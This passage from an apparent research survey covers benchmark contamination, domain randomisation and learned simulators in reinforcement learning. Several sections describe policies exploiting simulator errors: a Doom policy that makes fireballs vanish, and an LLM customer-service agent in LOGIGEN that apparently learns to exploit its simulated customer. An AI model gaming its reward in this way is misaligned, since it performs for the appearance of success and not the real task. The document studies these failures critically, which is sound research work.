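A generator can keep producing puzzles forever, but not all of them will necessarily be new. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) offer more than 100 generators in *REASONING GYM* and write that memorisation is not a concern because "no two generated instances are identical". The instances can't all be different at every setting. One of the puzzles asks the model to spell a word backwards, starting with three-letter words, and there are only 26³ = 17,576 three-letter strings and far fewer words.

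### 65,535 seeds, 21,495 boards

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them. In *RLiD*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to play a small version with one box on a 6-by-6 board. The model sees a picture of the board and makes up to 15 moves, each in one of four directions. The researchers used separate seeds for training and testing, as is usual, and then counted the boards.

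Different seeds can generate the same board, so a policy tested on held-out seeds may still see boards it trained on. The 65,535 training seeds produced only 21,495 distinct boards. The benchmark's 128 seeds produced 124 distinct boards, and 104 of those were also in the training pool. The 256 seeds set aside for choosing between versions of the policy produced 249 distinct boards, and 205 of those were also in the rest of the pool.

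These particular test seeds were not unlucky. When the researchers later generated 5,881 new candidates, 82% matched a training board. If a generator can make K equally likely boards and training uses n seeds, a new seed repeats a training board with probability

1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−n/K).

If all boards are equally likely, 65,535 training seeds would cover about 6% of a million possible boards, or 48% of 100,000. Real generators favour some boards over others, so counting duplicates is safer than calculating the expected number. The same audit found that 246 of 512 test seeds in a text version of Sokoban repeated a training puzzle. In FrozenLake, where the player crosses slippery ice without falling into a hole, 226 of 512 test boards repeated a training board.

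A policy that had memorised every board in the Sokoban pool, and learned nothing else, could solve about 84% of the benchmark. The trained policies scored about that much, so their benchmark scores alone could not rule out memorisation. (The audit counted the boards that training was allowed to use. A typical run drew at most 6,400 puzzles from the pool, so it may have missed many of them.)

Chen and colleagues then built a stricter test set of 1,024 puzzles. They rejected any candidate whose walls, target, box and player position exactly matched a board from training, from the benchmark or from the selection set. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, averaged over three training runs:

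| Training method | Benchmark | Stricter set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 83.7 | 76.7 | 7.0 |
| Imitating a policy that reads the board as text | 83.1 | 75.2 | 7.9 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | 81.2 | 4.7 |

All three methods still solved at least three-quarters of the stricter set, so the policies were not simply looking up exact boards. The researchers say the drop "does not isolate memorization", because the filter also changed the kind of board in the test. Boards that many seeds produce were the most likely to be in the training pool, so the filter mostly removed common boards and left rare ones. If rare boards are harder, even a policy that had memorised nothing would score lower on them.

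Some memorisation could also go undetected on the stricter set, because 728 of its 1,024 puzzles are rotated or reflected copies of training boards. The number rises to 914 if we also ignore where the player starts within the area it can reach. A cleaner experiment would choose the test boards first and train two policies, one with those boards in its training pool and one without. Any difference in their scores on those boards would then come from access to them during training.

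Test puzzles that duplicate training puzzles don't always inflate a score by much. In FrozenLake, Chen and colleagues' policy solved 18.5% of the usual test boards and 17.7% of 1,024 boards that had no copy in training. A comparison policy that wrote out its reasoning first solved 14.6% and 15.1%, respectively. However, both policies had little training, so they had little chance to memorise anything.

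Removing exact duplicates is easy. *CAST* (2026), which trains models on Sokoban, Minesweeper and the sliding-block game Rush Hour, computes a short fingerprint of every starting board so that it can use each board only once in training and keep test boards out of the training set. This check would miss a mirrored copy. To catch one, a program could generate all eight rotations and reflections of each board and fingerprint whichever comes first in a fixed order. *TuringSpace* (2026), which generates CAPTCHA-like puzzles, uses different seeds for training and test puzzles and shares no assets between them.

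### Varied boards and fresh attempts

Computing time limits how many attempts a model can make, so a designer has to choose between many puzzles and many attempts at each. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, tested this choice by training a language model with half a billion parameters on Sokoban. They kept the batch size fixed and varied the number of attempts per board. The first column below assumes their usual batch of 128 attempts, and the other figures are percentages of puzzles solved.

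| Boards per batch | Attempts per board | Sokoban | Sokoban with new vocabulary | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 21.1 | 20.2 | 18.0 |
| 8 | 16 | 20.3 | 21.5 | 19.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 20.3 | 19.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 | 4 | 20.7 | 25.4 | 21.5 |
| 64 | 2 | 19.9 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| 128 | 1 | 19.5 | 22.3 | 12.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models generalise best when trained on more varied boards, with about four attempts at each. The table supports this only weakly. Each test used 256 puzzles, which gives a standard error of two to three points, and ordinary Sokoban shows no difference. The clearest result is the low FrozenLake score with one or two attempts per board. This fits how GRPO works, since it compares attempts at the same board and a single attempt leaves it nothing to compare.

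They also varied how often training collected new attempts. Using each batch for a single update led to faster learning and better results on other tasks than using it for five or ten. They say this is because old attempts come from an earlier version of the policy and no longer show what the current one does wrong. But a new batch also brings new boards, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from fresh scenarios.

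In longer runs, the model's reasoning often shrank to a few fixed phrases, and then its performance collapsed. Attempts at the same puzzle began to earn nearly the same reward, which was a warning sign of the collapse. Training only on the puzzles with the most varied rewards delayed the collapse. In FrozenLake, dropping the half of the puzzles with the least varied rewards prevented it when the model was trained with PPO.

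*RAGEN-2* (2026) calls this kind of reasoning *template collapse* and detects it by checking which of 64 puzzles a piece of the model's reasoning fits best. If the reasoning no longer depends on the puzzle, the match is right only one time in 64. Such reasoning resembles the Brute's play in Atari, which did not depend on the screen.

### Harder puzzles and more kinds of puzzle

With a generator, a designer can also change the difficulty as the model improves. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two versions of a three-billion-parameter model to spell words backwards. One started with three-letter words and moved to longer ones whenever it scored above 70% over 20 training steps. The other practised on all lengths from the beginning. The first learned faster and finished with a higher score on 500 held-out words, including the longest ones.

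Zeng and colleagues applied a similar rule to many kinds of puzzle at once. For each kind, training draws puzzles from a range of difficulty levels. When the model solves at least 90% of the puzzles at the top level, the range moves up one level. The researchers compared this with fixed ranges on sorting and multiplication. With a narrow, easy range, the model eventually solved every puzzle, so all its answers to a puzzle earned the same reward and learning stopped. With a very wide range, most puzzles were too hard or too easy for the model to learn from. A fixed range that matched the test exactly did no better than the moving one.

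These ranges would be hard to set by hand. When the researchers trained models on 256 kinds of puzzle together, the top level reached after 400 steps varied from 0 to 12, depending on the puzzle. A fixed range of 0 to 20 included all of those levels but still did worse.

To test whether more kinds of puzzle help, they then trained each of four models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 kinds and tested them on 2,500 puzzles from 50 other kinds. Every model did better with a larger collection. Each generator could supply endless puzzles, so a lack of new seeds doesn't explain the poor results with one kind. The problem was narrow coverage, as it was for Decima when it trained only on quiet days.

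Finally, they used all 400 of their puzzle types to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original 136,000 problems. Its average over six reasoning benchmarks rose by 3.37 points. Continuing the original training added 0.49 points and took more than three times as much computing. That comparison is biased towards the puzzles, because almost any new material might help a model that has stopped improving on its old problems. A fairer comparison started from a model with no earlier reinforcement learning on reasoning and used the same training set-up for both datasets. Training on the puzzles produced scores about two points higher than training on about 103,000 mathematics problems.

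The number of puzzle types may matter less than how varied they are. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) chains puzzles whenever the output of one can serve as the input of another. Training on chains made from 50 basic types worked about as well as training on 300 separate types. Writing good types is still slow. Zeng and colleagues wrote all 400 of theirs by hand, partly because language models struggled to write verifiers that could handle every sort of answer. If a verifier accepts some wrong answers, that is a simulator quirk the model can exploit on every seed.

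### Does a pretrained model need fewer scenarios?

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that training on a single problem substantially improved a model's reasoning, and could match training on thousands. The paper attributes the improvement to an ability the model already had, which training only brought out. In Procgen, by contrast, a network trained from scratch on one difficult level learned nothing.

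Repeating problems also seems to do less harm than one might expect. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) held total training constant and varied how often each problem came up. Results depended mainly on the number of training steps rather than the number of different problems, though the model clearly overfitted once each problem came up 100 times.

Some of this evidence may be misleading. *Prompt replay* (2026) trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family on the same 32 problems at every step and did not find the expected overfitting. The researchers discount this result because Qwen 2.5 models can improve even when the rewards are random. The same doubt applies to work by Stojanovski and colleagues, who trained two models on generated mathematics puzzles. The Qwen 2.5 model gained 9.7 points on a standard mathematics test, while a Llama model of similar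 size gained only 1.1.

Other experiments suggest that pretraining helps much less with unfamiliar tasks. Wang and colleagues found that larger models did much better at an online shopping task but only slightly better at Sokoban and FrozenLake, which they attributed to the grid puzzles having little in common with pretraining text. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) used synthetic tasks to control what a model had practised, and reports that the benefits of reinforcement learning collapsed on problems outside what it had practised. The models that Zeng and colleagues trained on one kind of puzzle were also pretrained, but they needed training on many more kinds to do well on new ones.

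These results fit together if a pretrained model needs only a few scenarios to start using a skill it already has, but many to learn a new one. One could test this directly by training a pretrained network and an untrained one of the same design on 10, 100 and 1,000 distinct boards, then comparing their scores on unseen boards. However, the untrained network might never earn a reward, which would make it impossible to tell how many scenarios it needs. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025), networks without pretraining could not learn a small grid-world task because rewards were too rare.

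## Robots trained in randomised physics

A robot simulator only approximates physics, whereas a Sokoban program applies the game's actual rules. The simulator calculates how a finger presses on a cube, how much friction a joint has and how quickly a motor responds, and some of the results are wrong in the same way in every run. A policy can exploit these errors no matter how many seeds it trains on, because a new seed usually changes the starting positions but not the simulated physics.

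### An error that every run shares

Suppose a robot has to reach a target. At each step it reads its distance from the target and moves by k times that distance. In a simulator without sensor delay, the best choice is k = 1, which reaches the target in one step from any starting point. On the real robot, each reading arrives one step late. If the robot starts one metre away with k = 1, its distance from the target goes 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and so on, and it never stops swinging. With a delay of two steps, the swings grow. A policy with k = 0.25 settles on the target with no delay or with a delay of one or two steps, but training in the simulator without delay would still favour k = 1, even from a million start positions.

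Muratore and colleagues saw this kind of failure on two laboratory machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre and one that moves a cart to balance a pole. Policies trained on a single model, with every parameter set to the manufacturer's value, solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they failed all but two of the ball trials and every pole trial. The researchers suspect that friction caused the failures in the ball task, but they did not test this.

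### Drawing the physics afresh for each run

*Domain randomisation* means choosing new physical or visual parameters for the simulator at random in each run, so that the policy must work across all of them. A scenario ξ includes a friction coefficient and a delay as well as a start state. If the delay in the example is equally likely to be zero, one or two steps, k = 1 does badly in two runs out of three, and training will favour a gentler value of k.

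The designer has to choose which parameters to vary and how widely. The table compares the ball-balancer with the robot hand in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), from OpenAI. It gives the hand's ranges at the end of training.

| Parameter | Ball-balancer | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity (m/s²) | around 9.81, standard deviation 1.96 | 6 to 14 |
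| Mass of the ball or cube (g) | around 5, standard deviation 0.6 | 36 to 158 |
| Ball radius or cube width (mm) | around 19.6, standard deviation 3.9 | 49 to 66 |

The ball-balancer's simulator also varies the friction between ball and plate by a factor of 40 and delays the motor commands by up to 60 milliseconds. Neither machine will operate under gravity of 6 or 14 m/s², but varying gravity may still help because an error in gravity can have much the same effect as an error in mass or motor strength.

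According to *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017), Jakobi proposed in 1997 that designers should completely randomise the aspects of a simulator that have no basis in reality and slightly randomise those that do. Tobin, Fong and colleagues applied this idea to images in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation* (2017), training a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The network could then locate real objects to within 1.5 cm. This was not reinforcement learning, because the network learned from correct positions rather than from a reward.

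Akkaya and colleagues later tested the effect of randomising the images used to train their network to estimate the cube's orientation. Without randomisation, the network's error was 4° in simulation and 129° on real images. With it, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, randomised the physics instead. Their simulated arm learned to push an object to a chosen place, and the policy did about as well on a real arm without further training.

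### A hand that turns a Rubik's cube

Choosing ranges by hand takes a lot of trial and error, so Akkaya and colleagues developed a rule that adjusts them during training. Their method, *automatic domain randomisation*, starts with a single simulator calibrated to the real hand, in which nothing varies. It then repeats these steps alongside ordinary training:

1. Pick one parameter and one end of its range at random, and set the parameter to that value. Draw all the other parameters from their current ranges.
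2. Run the policy and count how many goals it achieves.
3. After enough runs at that end of the range, average the counts.
4. If the average is above an upper threshold, move that end outwards by a fixed amount. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inwards.

Each range therefore widens for as long as the policy can cope with its extremes. The researchers first tested this on a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to one requested orientation after another, up to 50 times. They averaged the number of successes over 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones:

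| How the ranges were set | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, months of training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The simulated trials all used ranges similar to the hand-chosen ones. The first two policies performed about equally well in those trials, but one did five times better on the real hand.

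The comparison is less clear as evidence against hand-chosen ranges in general. In an earlier project, a policy trained with the same hand-chosen ranges averaged 18.8 successes, but only after the team had tuned the simulator to the hardware of the time. The same policy later scored 4.0 on the rebuilt hand. The automatic method's clearest advantage is therefore that it needs less tuning. The policy in the last row also had much more computing power, so its wider ranges may not explain all of its lead.

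For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software worked out the moves and the hand only had to carry them out. All ten trials used the same scramble, which took 43 successful face turns and flips of the cube to solve. The best policy averaged 26.8 successes. It completed at least half the sequence in 60% of trials and all of it in 20%. Two full solves in ten trials are consistent with a true rate between about 3% and 56%. These trials relied on sensors inside the cube to measure the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the policy averaged 12.8 successes and never solved the cube.

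With the same amount of training, the average was 1.8 for hand-chosen ranges and 3.8 for automatic ranges, so most of the improvement on this task came with the much longer training.

### How memory lets a policy adapt

The physical parameters mostly stay the same throughout a run, so a policy can learn about them from the effects of its own actions. In the delay example, a policy with memory could make one small move, count the steps until the reading changes, and allow for the delay from then on. A policy without memory has to use the same compromise value of k for every delay.

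Akkaya and colleagues looked for signs that the hand's policy used its memory to learn the physics of each trial. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube took roughly 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which took about 4 seconds. Part of that improvement came from the cube settling into a better position, so the researchers also erased the policy's memory in the middle of a trial. The next flip took longer, and then the times fell again. When they changed the physics instead, the policy slowed down similarly and was also more likely to drop the cube, probably because it was still acting on what it had learned about the old physics.

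They then trained a small network to predict the simulator's parameters from the policy's memory. At the start of a run, the network was barely better than chance at predicting whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, but its accuracy rose above 80% as the run went on. For the cube's mass, accuracy reached only 50–60%, perhaps because mass makes less difference to how the hand should turn a face.

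### SPOTA: when to stop adding simulators

A designer also has to decide how many random simulators are enough. Muratore and colleagues' method, SPOTA, trains on a fixed sample of simulators and estimates how much a better policy could still gain. Each round has six steps:

1. Draw a set of simulators, five in the first round, and train a *candidate* policy on them.
2. Draw a fresh set, only one simulator in the first round, and train a *reference* policy on it, starting from the candidate. Do this 20 times.
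3. Run the candidate in each reference's simulators, and run the reference there too, with the same start states and sensor noise. Subtract the candidate's score from the reference's.
4. If the candidate scores higher, the reference is not the best policy for that simulator. Look for a better one among the other references, and if there is none, count the difference as zero.
5. Average the differences and compute an upper confidence bound on the average.
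6. If the bound is no higher than a chosen threshold, keep the candidate. Otherwise, start again with more simulators.

For step 5, SPOTA draws 1,000 new samples from the recorded differences, with replacement, and averages each one. If Ḡ is the original average and q is the value that 5% of the new averages fall below, the bound is

2Ḡ − q.

The true loss should then have about a 95% chance of being below the bound. This loss is the *optimality gap*, J(θ*) − J(θ̂), described in the PEGASUS section as the real loss from training on a sample. The estimate tends to be too high because each reference has trained on the same simulators used for the comparison. In the paper's toy problem, a policy sets the spring of a catapult that may be on Mars or Venus to keep the flight low. After 30 random draws of the planet, the estimated loss was 4.97 metres of extra height and the true loss was 4.23 metres.

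In the robot experiments, a policy could earn at most one point per time step, over 2,000 steps with the ball and 2,500 with the pole. The researchers set the stopping thresholds at 50 and 60 points, and the final bounds were 46.4 and 55.1. Policies from both SPOTA and EPOpt succeeded in most trials on the real machines. EPOpt concentrates on the lowest-scoring draws and has no such stopping rule. The tests are good evidence for randomisation, but they don't show that the stopping rule produced better policies.

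The bound also applies only to the average loss over all the simulators, so the loss in any one of them, or on the single real machine, can be larger. If the references are badly trained, the bound will be too low. The check also takes a lot of training, since each round requires 21 runs and only a fifth of the first round's training data goes into the candidate.

SPOTA's main assumption is that the real machine resembles one of the possible draws. All the policies did worse than expected on the real cart, and the researchers put this down to effects the simulator left out, such as wear on a plastic gear.

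### What theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, proved limits on how much a policy can lose when it moves from randomised simulators to reality. They treat the simulator as a set of M possible worlds, one of which is exactly the real one, and assume that training finds the policy with the best average score over these worlds, among all policies with memory. The loss is the best policy's score in the real world minus the trained policy's score there. If each step earns at most one point, the loss can't exceed H, the number of steps.

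For the first part of the proof, suppose that some policy loses at most C in every world. The trained policy has the best average score, so its average loss is also at most C. Losses are never negative, so its loss in the real world is no more than its total loss across all worlds, which is at most M × C.

Chen and colleagues then construct a policy with a small C, which explores until it knows enough about its world to act well. This gives a loss of at most a constant times

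D · √( M³ · H · log(MH) ).

Here D is an upper bound on the average number of steps a policy needs to get from any state to any other when it is trying to get there. The total loss grows only slightly faster than the square root of H, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero in long runs. If every pair of worlds differs clearly in the effect of at least one action, the total loss grows even more slowly, as a power of the logarithm of H. Chen and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no policy can avoid a loss of order √(DMH).

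These results depend on memory, because a policy without it can't identify which world it is in. They also assume that D is finite. The Rubik's cube task breaks this assumption, because a hand that has dropped its cube can't pick it up again. If D is infinite, the loss can grow in proportion to H.

Even where the assumptions hold, the guarantee needs very long runs. Without the constant and the logarithm, the formula gives a loss below H only when H exceeds D² × M³. With M = 100 worlds and D = 10, that is 100 million steps, which would take three months at the hand's 12.5 decisions per second.

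Real parameters such as friction vary continuously, so there are infinitely many possible worlds. The theory then applies only if the policy gets similar scores in similar worlds, and the main term of the bound is divided by the probability that a random draw is close to reality. If the ranges contain nothing close to the real values, that probability is zero and there is no guarantee. Ranges that are too wide make it small, and doubling the width of 20 independent ranges would divide it by about a million. Yet the Rubik's cube hand did better with wider ranges, so the bound is a poor guide to how wide they should be.

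### Cautious policies and slow learning

A policy that works in many simulators may be slower than necessary in each of them. In the delay example, a robot without delay still has 24% of the distance left after five steps under the policy with k = 0.25, but it would finish in one step with k = 1.

*Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the robot maker Apptronik and the University of Texas at Austin, describes this caution as a known drawback of excessive randomisation. According to the paper, robotics teams have therefore moved towards measuring their robots carefully and training in one accurate simulator.

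Wide ranges also make learning harder. Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch with four fixed range widths, and the policies with wider ranges took longer to train. Policies learned faster with automatic ranges, which began narrow and widened as the policy improved, than with any of the fixed ones. The researchers suspect that a new policy would never earn enough reward to learn if the task were hard enough and the ranges wide enough.

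An accurate simulator can cause the same difficulty. A humanoid robot usually starts learning to walk by trying random joint positions, which makes a light robot stutter and then step. A heavy robot needs stiffer joint control to hold itself up. Morgenstein and colleagues estimate that scaling all of a robot's dimensions by a factor c increases the required stiffness by c⁴ but the motors' maximum torque by only c³. Doubling a robot's size therefore halves its maximum torque relative to the stiffness it needs. Its random movements soon push the motors to their limits, and the policy learns little from them.

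Their solution uses two simulators. The first is deliberately unrealistic, with soft joint control and no joint friction, delay or torque limits. While a policy learns to walk there, a second network learns to predict the robot's next pose. A new policy then trains in the accurate simulator, with a reward for matching the predicted poses. The first policy can be allowed to exploit any simulator error, because the new policy has to reproduce the movements under realistic physics. Go-Explore similarly solved a deterministic game first, then trained a policy to cope with randomness.

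The team used this method to get Apptronik's Apollo robot walking. They report no success rates and no comparison with ordinary training, so the case shows that the method can work but not that it works better.

### Ranges that miss reality

If the real value lies outside a range, the designer can correct the range with trials on the real robot. In *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020) train a policy in simulation, run it a few times on the robot, and fit a statistical model that predicts which ranges would give the best score on the robot. They then train a new policy with those ranges and repeat.

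The tests used two robots, one that swings a pendulum upright and one that swings a ball on a string into a cup. Each method produced 20 policies, and each policy ran five times on the real robot. Policies trained without randomisation solved the tasks in simulation but failed on the robots. Training with fixed randomisation ranges worked for the typical pendulum policy, though results varied a lot. Adapting the ranges gave better typical scores and less variation.

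Small errors were apparently enough to cause the failures. For the pendulum, the method settled on average masses and lengths within 10% of the data-sheet values. The researchers believe that such small differences together changed the robot's behaviour enough to make the policies trained without randomisation fail.

The ball-in-a-cup policy receives only the time as input, so it plays back a fixed series of movements, like the memorised sequences in Atari games. It can't adapt to a particular string. Randomisation still helped, presumably because training could favour movements that work across slightly different strings.

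Randomising a simulator's parameters can't cover effects that the simulator doesn't model. Akkaya and colleagues tried to allow for such effects by mixing the policy's commands with those of a second network, whose random weights changed at the start of each run. They also put the real robot hand in a rubber glove, tied some of its fingers together and poked the cube with a plush giraffe. The policy could still make several turns, but the researchers did not measure how much worse it did.

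### Objects that always start in the same place

A simulator with good physics can still cover only a narrow range of situations. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for barely visible changes in where the objects start. Leading models succeed on these test tasks more than 90% of the time.

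In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved the objects further. Two models, OpenVLA and pi0, failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 of the simulator's distance units from its usual place. A newer model, pi0.5, did not fail completely until about 0.4 units. The robot arm often reached for the place where the object had been in training. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing the robot was supposed to pick up, the arm grasped at the empty spot.

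In one group of tasks with moved objects, pi0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time, so the collapse to 0% described in the paper's summary does not apply to every model and test.

These models learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, so they did not overfit to a simulated reward. The results are still evidence of how narrow coverage affects a policy, whatever the training method. A reward computed from the same few start positions would not train a policy to locate the object either, because a memorised reach would earn the maximum reward.

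Some of the models' apparent robustness was also misleading. They did fairly well when the researchers reworded the instructions, but they made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. A model that ignores its instruction will pass any test that changes only the wording. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a later benchmark, measures how much each model's score changes from its score in undisturbed conditions. That measure alone would not detect such a model, so a tester also needs tasks in which a new instruction requires a different movement.

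## Simulators that are neural networks

A physics simulator computes a robot's next pose from hand-written equations. A neural network can instead learn from recordings to predict what happens next, given the current situation and the policy's action. A program feeds each prediction back in as the new situation, along with the policy's next action, until the run ends. Such a network is called a *learned simulator* or *world model*. A language model can also play part of the environment, such as a customer who wants a refund, and may need only written instructions to do so.

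Learned simulators are useful where nobody can write down the rules, as with customer behavior. Their quirks are harder to find than those of a physics engine, because no line of code contains them. They also tend to be worst in situations missing from the simulator's training data, and a policy keeps reaching such situations as it trains.

### Sampling temperature

These networks usually give probabilities for several possible next events, and a program draws one of them. The *sampling temperature* T sets how random the draw is. If the network gives event i a probability of pᵢ, the program draws it with a probability proportional to

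pᵢ^(1/T).

At temperature T = 1, the program uses the network's probabilities unchanged. A higher temperature makes them more equal, and a lower one makes the most likely event even more likely. Suppose a simulated customer accepts an exchange with probability 0.6 and asks about the price with probability 0.4. At T = 0.1, the odds of acceptance rise from 1.5:1 to about 58:1, so the customer accepts 98% of the time.

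When the simulator's sampling temperature is near zero, it gives almost the same response to a given input whatever the seed. Even with fresh seeds, the policy then in effect trains on one fixed scenario for each start state.

### Doom monsters that never fired

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a policy for a level of the video game Doom entirely inside a neural network. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the player has to dodge them. The reward is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The level counts as solved when the average over 100 runs exceeds 750. The researchers worked in five steps:

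1. Record 10,000 runs of the real game with random actions.
2. Train one network to compress each picture into 64 numbers.
3. Train a second network, which has a memory, to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player dies.
4. Search for the 1,088 policy weights that give the longest survival inside the second network.
5. Test the policy in the real game.

In early experiments, the policy found a way of moving that, in some runs, kept the monsters from firing at all. If a fireball started to form, the policy's movements made it disappear. This trick doesn't work in the real game. The network had learned only from random play, so its predictions could be wrong in the unusual situations that a purposeful policy reached. The policy also received the contents of the network's memory as input. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state,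 which makes the engine much easier to manipulate.

They then trained policies at five temperatures. The table gives the average number of steps survived and the spread between runs:

| Temperature | Score in the network | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
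| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on a public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the policies had nearly perfect training scores but did no better than random play in the real game. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the policy did. The network represents "a fireball appears" and "nothing happens" as separate possible futures, and at a low temperature the program never switched to the one with the fireball. Every policy therefore survived, and the reward contained no information about how to dodge. This failure differs from the disappearing fireballs, which depended on the policy's movements.

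At a temperature of 1.15, the simulated game was harder than the real one, and the policy did better in the real game than in training. The extra randomness made exploits unreliable, much as sticky actions disrupt a memorised sequence of moves in an Atari game.

Too much noise also makes training less effective. At higher temperatures, fireballs followed less predictable paths, and the player sometimes died for no apparent reason. Skilful dodging then earns little more than clumsy dodging, so the policy has less to learn from. At a temperature of 1.30, the policy only just solved the real level. It also played more cautiously, with much less variation between runs.

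The real-game scores at temperatures 1.00 and 1.15 differ by about three standard errors, so luck in the test runs probably doesn't explain the difference. But the spreads don't measure how much the scores would change if the researchers repeated the training. The researchers also had to test in the real game to choose 1.15. Picking the best of only five temperatures can't have inflated the best score by much, but a designer with no access to the real task would not have known which temperature to use.

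### A customer with predictable replies

A language model that plays a customer can cause the same problem. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains language models as customer-service agents that talk to a customer and change records in a database. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight language model, plays the customer from a written description of the task. An ordinary program computes the reward by comparing the database with the correct final state, so the conversation affects the reward only through changes to the database. But the agent might still learn phrases that make this particular customer model give extra hints or agree too easily.

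To test for this, the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a subset of their tasks, once with the simulated customer at temperature 0.1 and once at 1.0. They skipped the usual first stage, in which the agent learns to imitate successful conversations. During training, they tested both agents on τ²-bench, a public set of customer-service tasks, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the customer.

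The agent trained at 0.1 learned faster and earned more reward than the agent trained at 1.0. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, the 0.1 agent's score on the retail tasks peaked around training steps 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. The 1.0 agent's score stayed level or improved, and eventually overtook it. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, the 0.1 agent's scores stayed high throughout.

The benchmark tasks were held out, but testing on them revealed the decline only when the customer was also changed. A designer who watched only the training reward would have kept training, while one who also tested with GPT-4.1 as the customer could have stopped near step 650.

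Zeng and colleagues interpret the decline as exploitation of the simulator. That is plausible, but the evidence is a single comparison with one base model, one training customer, two temperatures and one substitute customer. They report no repeated training runs and no analysis of which phrases the agent learned. The higher training reward is weak evidence of exploitation, because consistent replies also reduce noise and can speed up learning that doesn't exploit the simulator. GPT-4.1 is also a language model, so a lower score with it doesn't establish that the agent became worse at serving people.

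The finding also bears on LOGIGEN's main result, a 79.5% success rate on τ²-bench. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing, though at temperature 1.0 in training. Several of the systems the paper compares it with were tested with GPT-4.1 as the customer. Testing the final agent with GPT-4.1 as well would show how much of its lead depends on being tested with the same customer model it trained with.

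LOGIGEN uses a language model only for the customer, and its database is ordinary software. Some other designers use a language model to simulate the software too. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in this role on 400 cases from 167 software environments. Each model received the current records, a command and the code that carries out the command, and had to predict the reply and any changes to the records.

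When a command changed nothing, the models got the records right at least 97% of the time. When one or two values had to change, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the right reply in 80% of cases but exactly the right records in only 22%. With seven or more changes, it got the records right in 4%. Some of these errors may be unavoidable, because the correct records can depend on clock times that the model didn't receive. An agent in such an environment could still get a convincing confirmation while the records that determine its reward are wrong. Writing the simulator in ordinary code, where possible, avoids this problem.

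### A walking robot that never falls in the recordings

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator for a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. The model's creators released their code, one trained network and 200 seconds of simulated walking. The network reads the robot's last 32 states and joint commands and predicts the next state, with 50 steps to each simulated second. The robot never falls in the 10,000 recorded steps, whereas the Doom recordings included many deaths. It always trots and follows only about twenty different commands for speed and direction.

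Singh trained new simulators on this recording, trained policies inside them, and then tested the policies in a conventional physics simulator. The original team's policy fell in 1 of 80 runs there, while policies from three of the new simulators fell in all 80. Inside the learned simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 runs had ended in a fall, so the policies got almost no training signal to avoid falling. Even when Singh gave these simulators the true sequence of states leading up to a real fall, they predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. The policies' simulated states and commands were also about seven times as far from the recorded training data as those of the original team's policy.

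The lack of falls can't be the whole explanation, because some policies trained in the released network could walk even though it also failed to predict any of eight such falls. Singh also generated six million steps in the physics simulator, including runs by earlier policies and runs with heavy noise, and trained new simulators on them. Policies trained in these new simulators didn't walk either.

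In one of the new simulators, training failed in the opposite way. Like the released version, this simulator subtracted a penalty from the reward when its predictions were uncertain. The penalty was larger than any reward the policy could get by walking, so the policy learned to end each run immediately. The average simulated run shrank from 228 steps to one. Singh attributes part of this failure to design mistakes, including far too little training on the new data.

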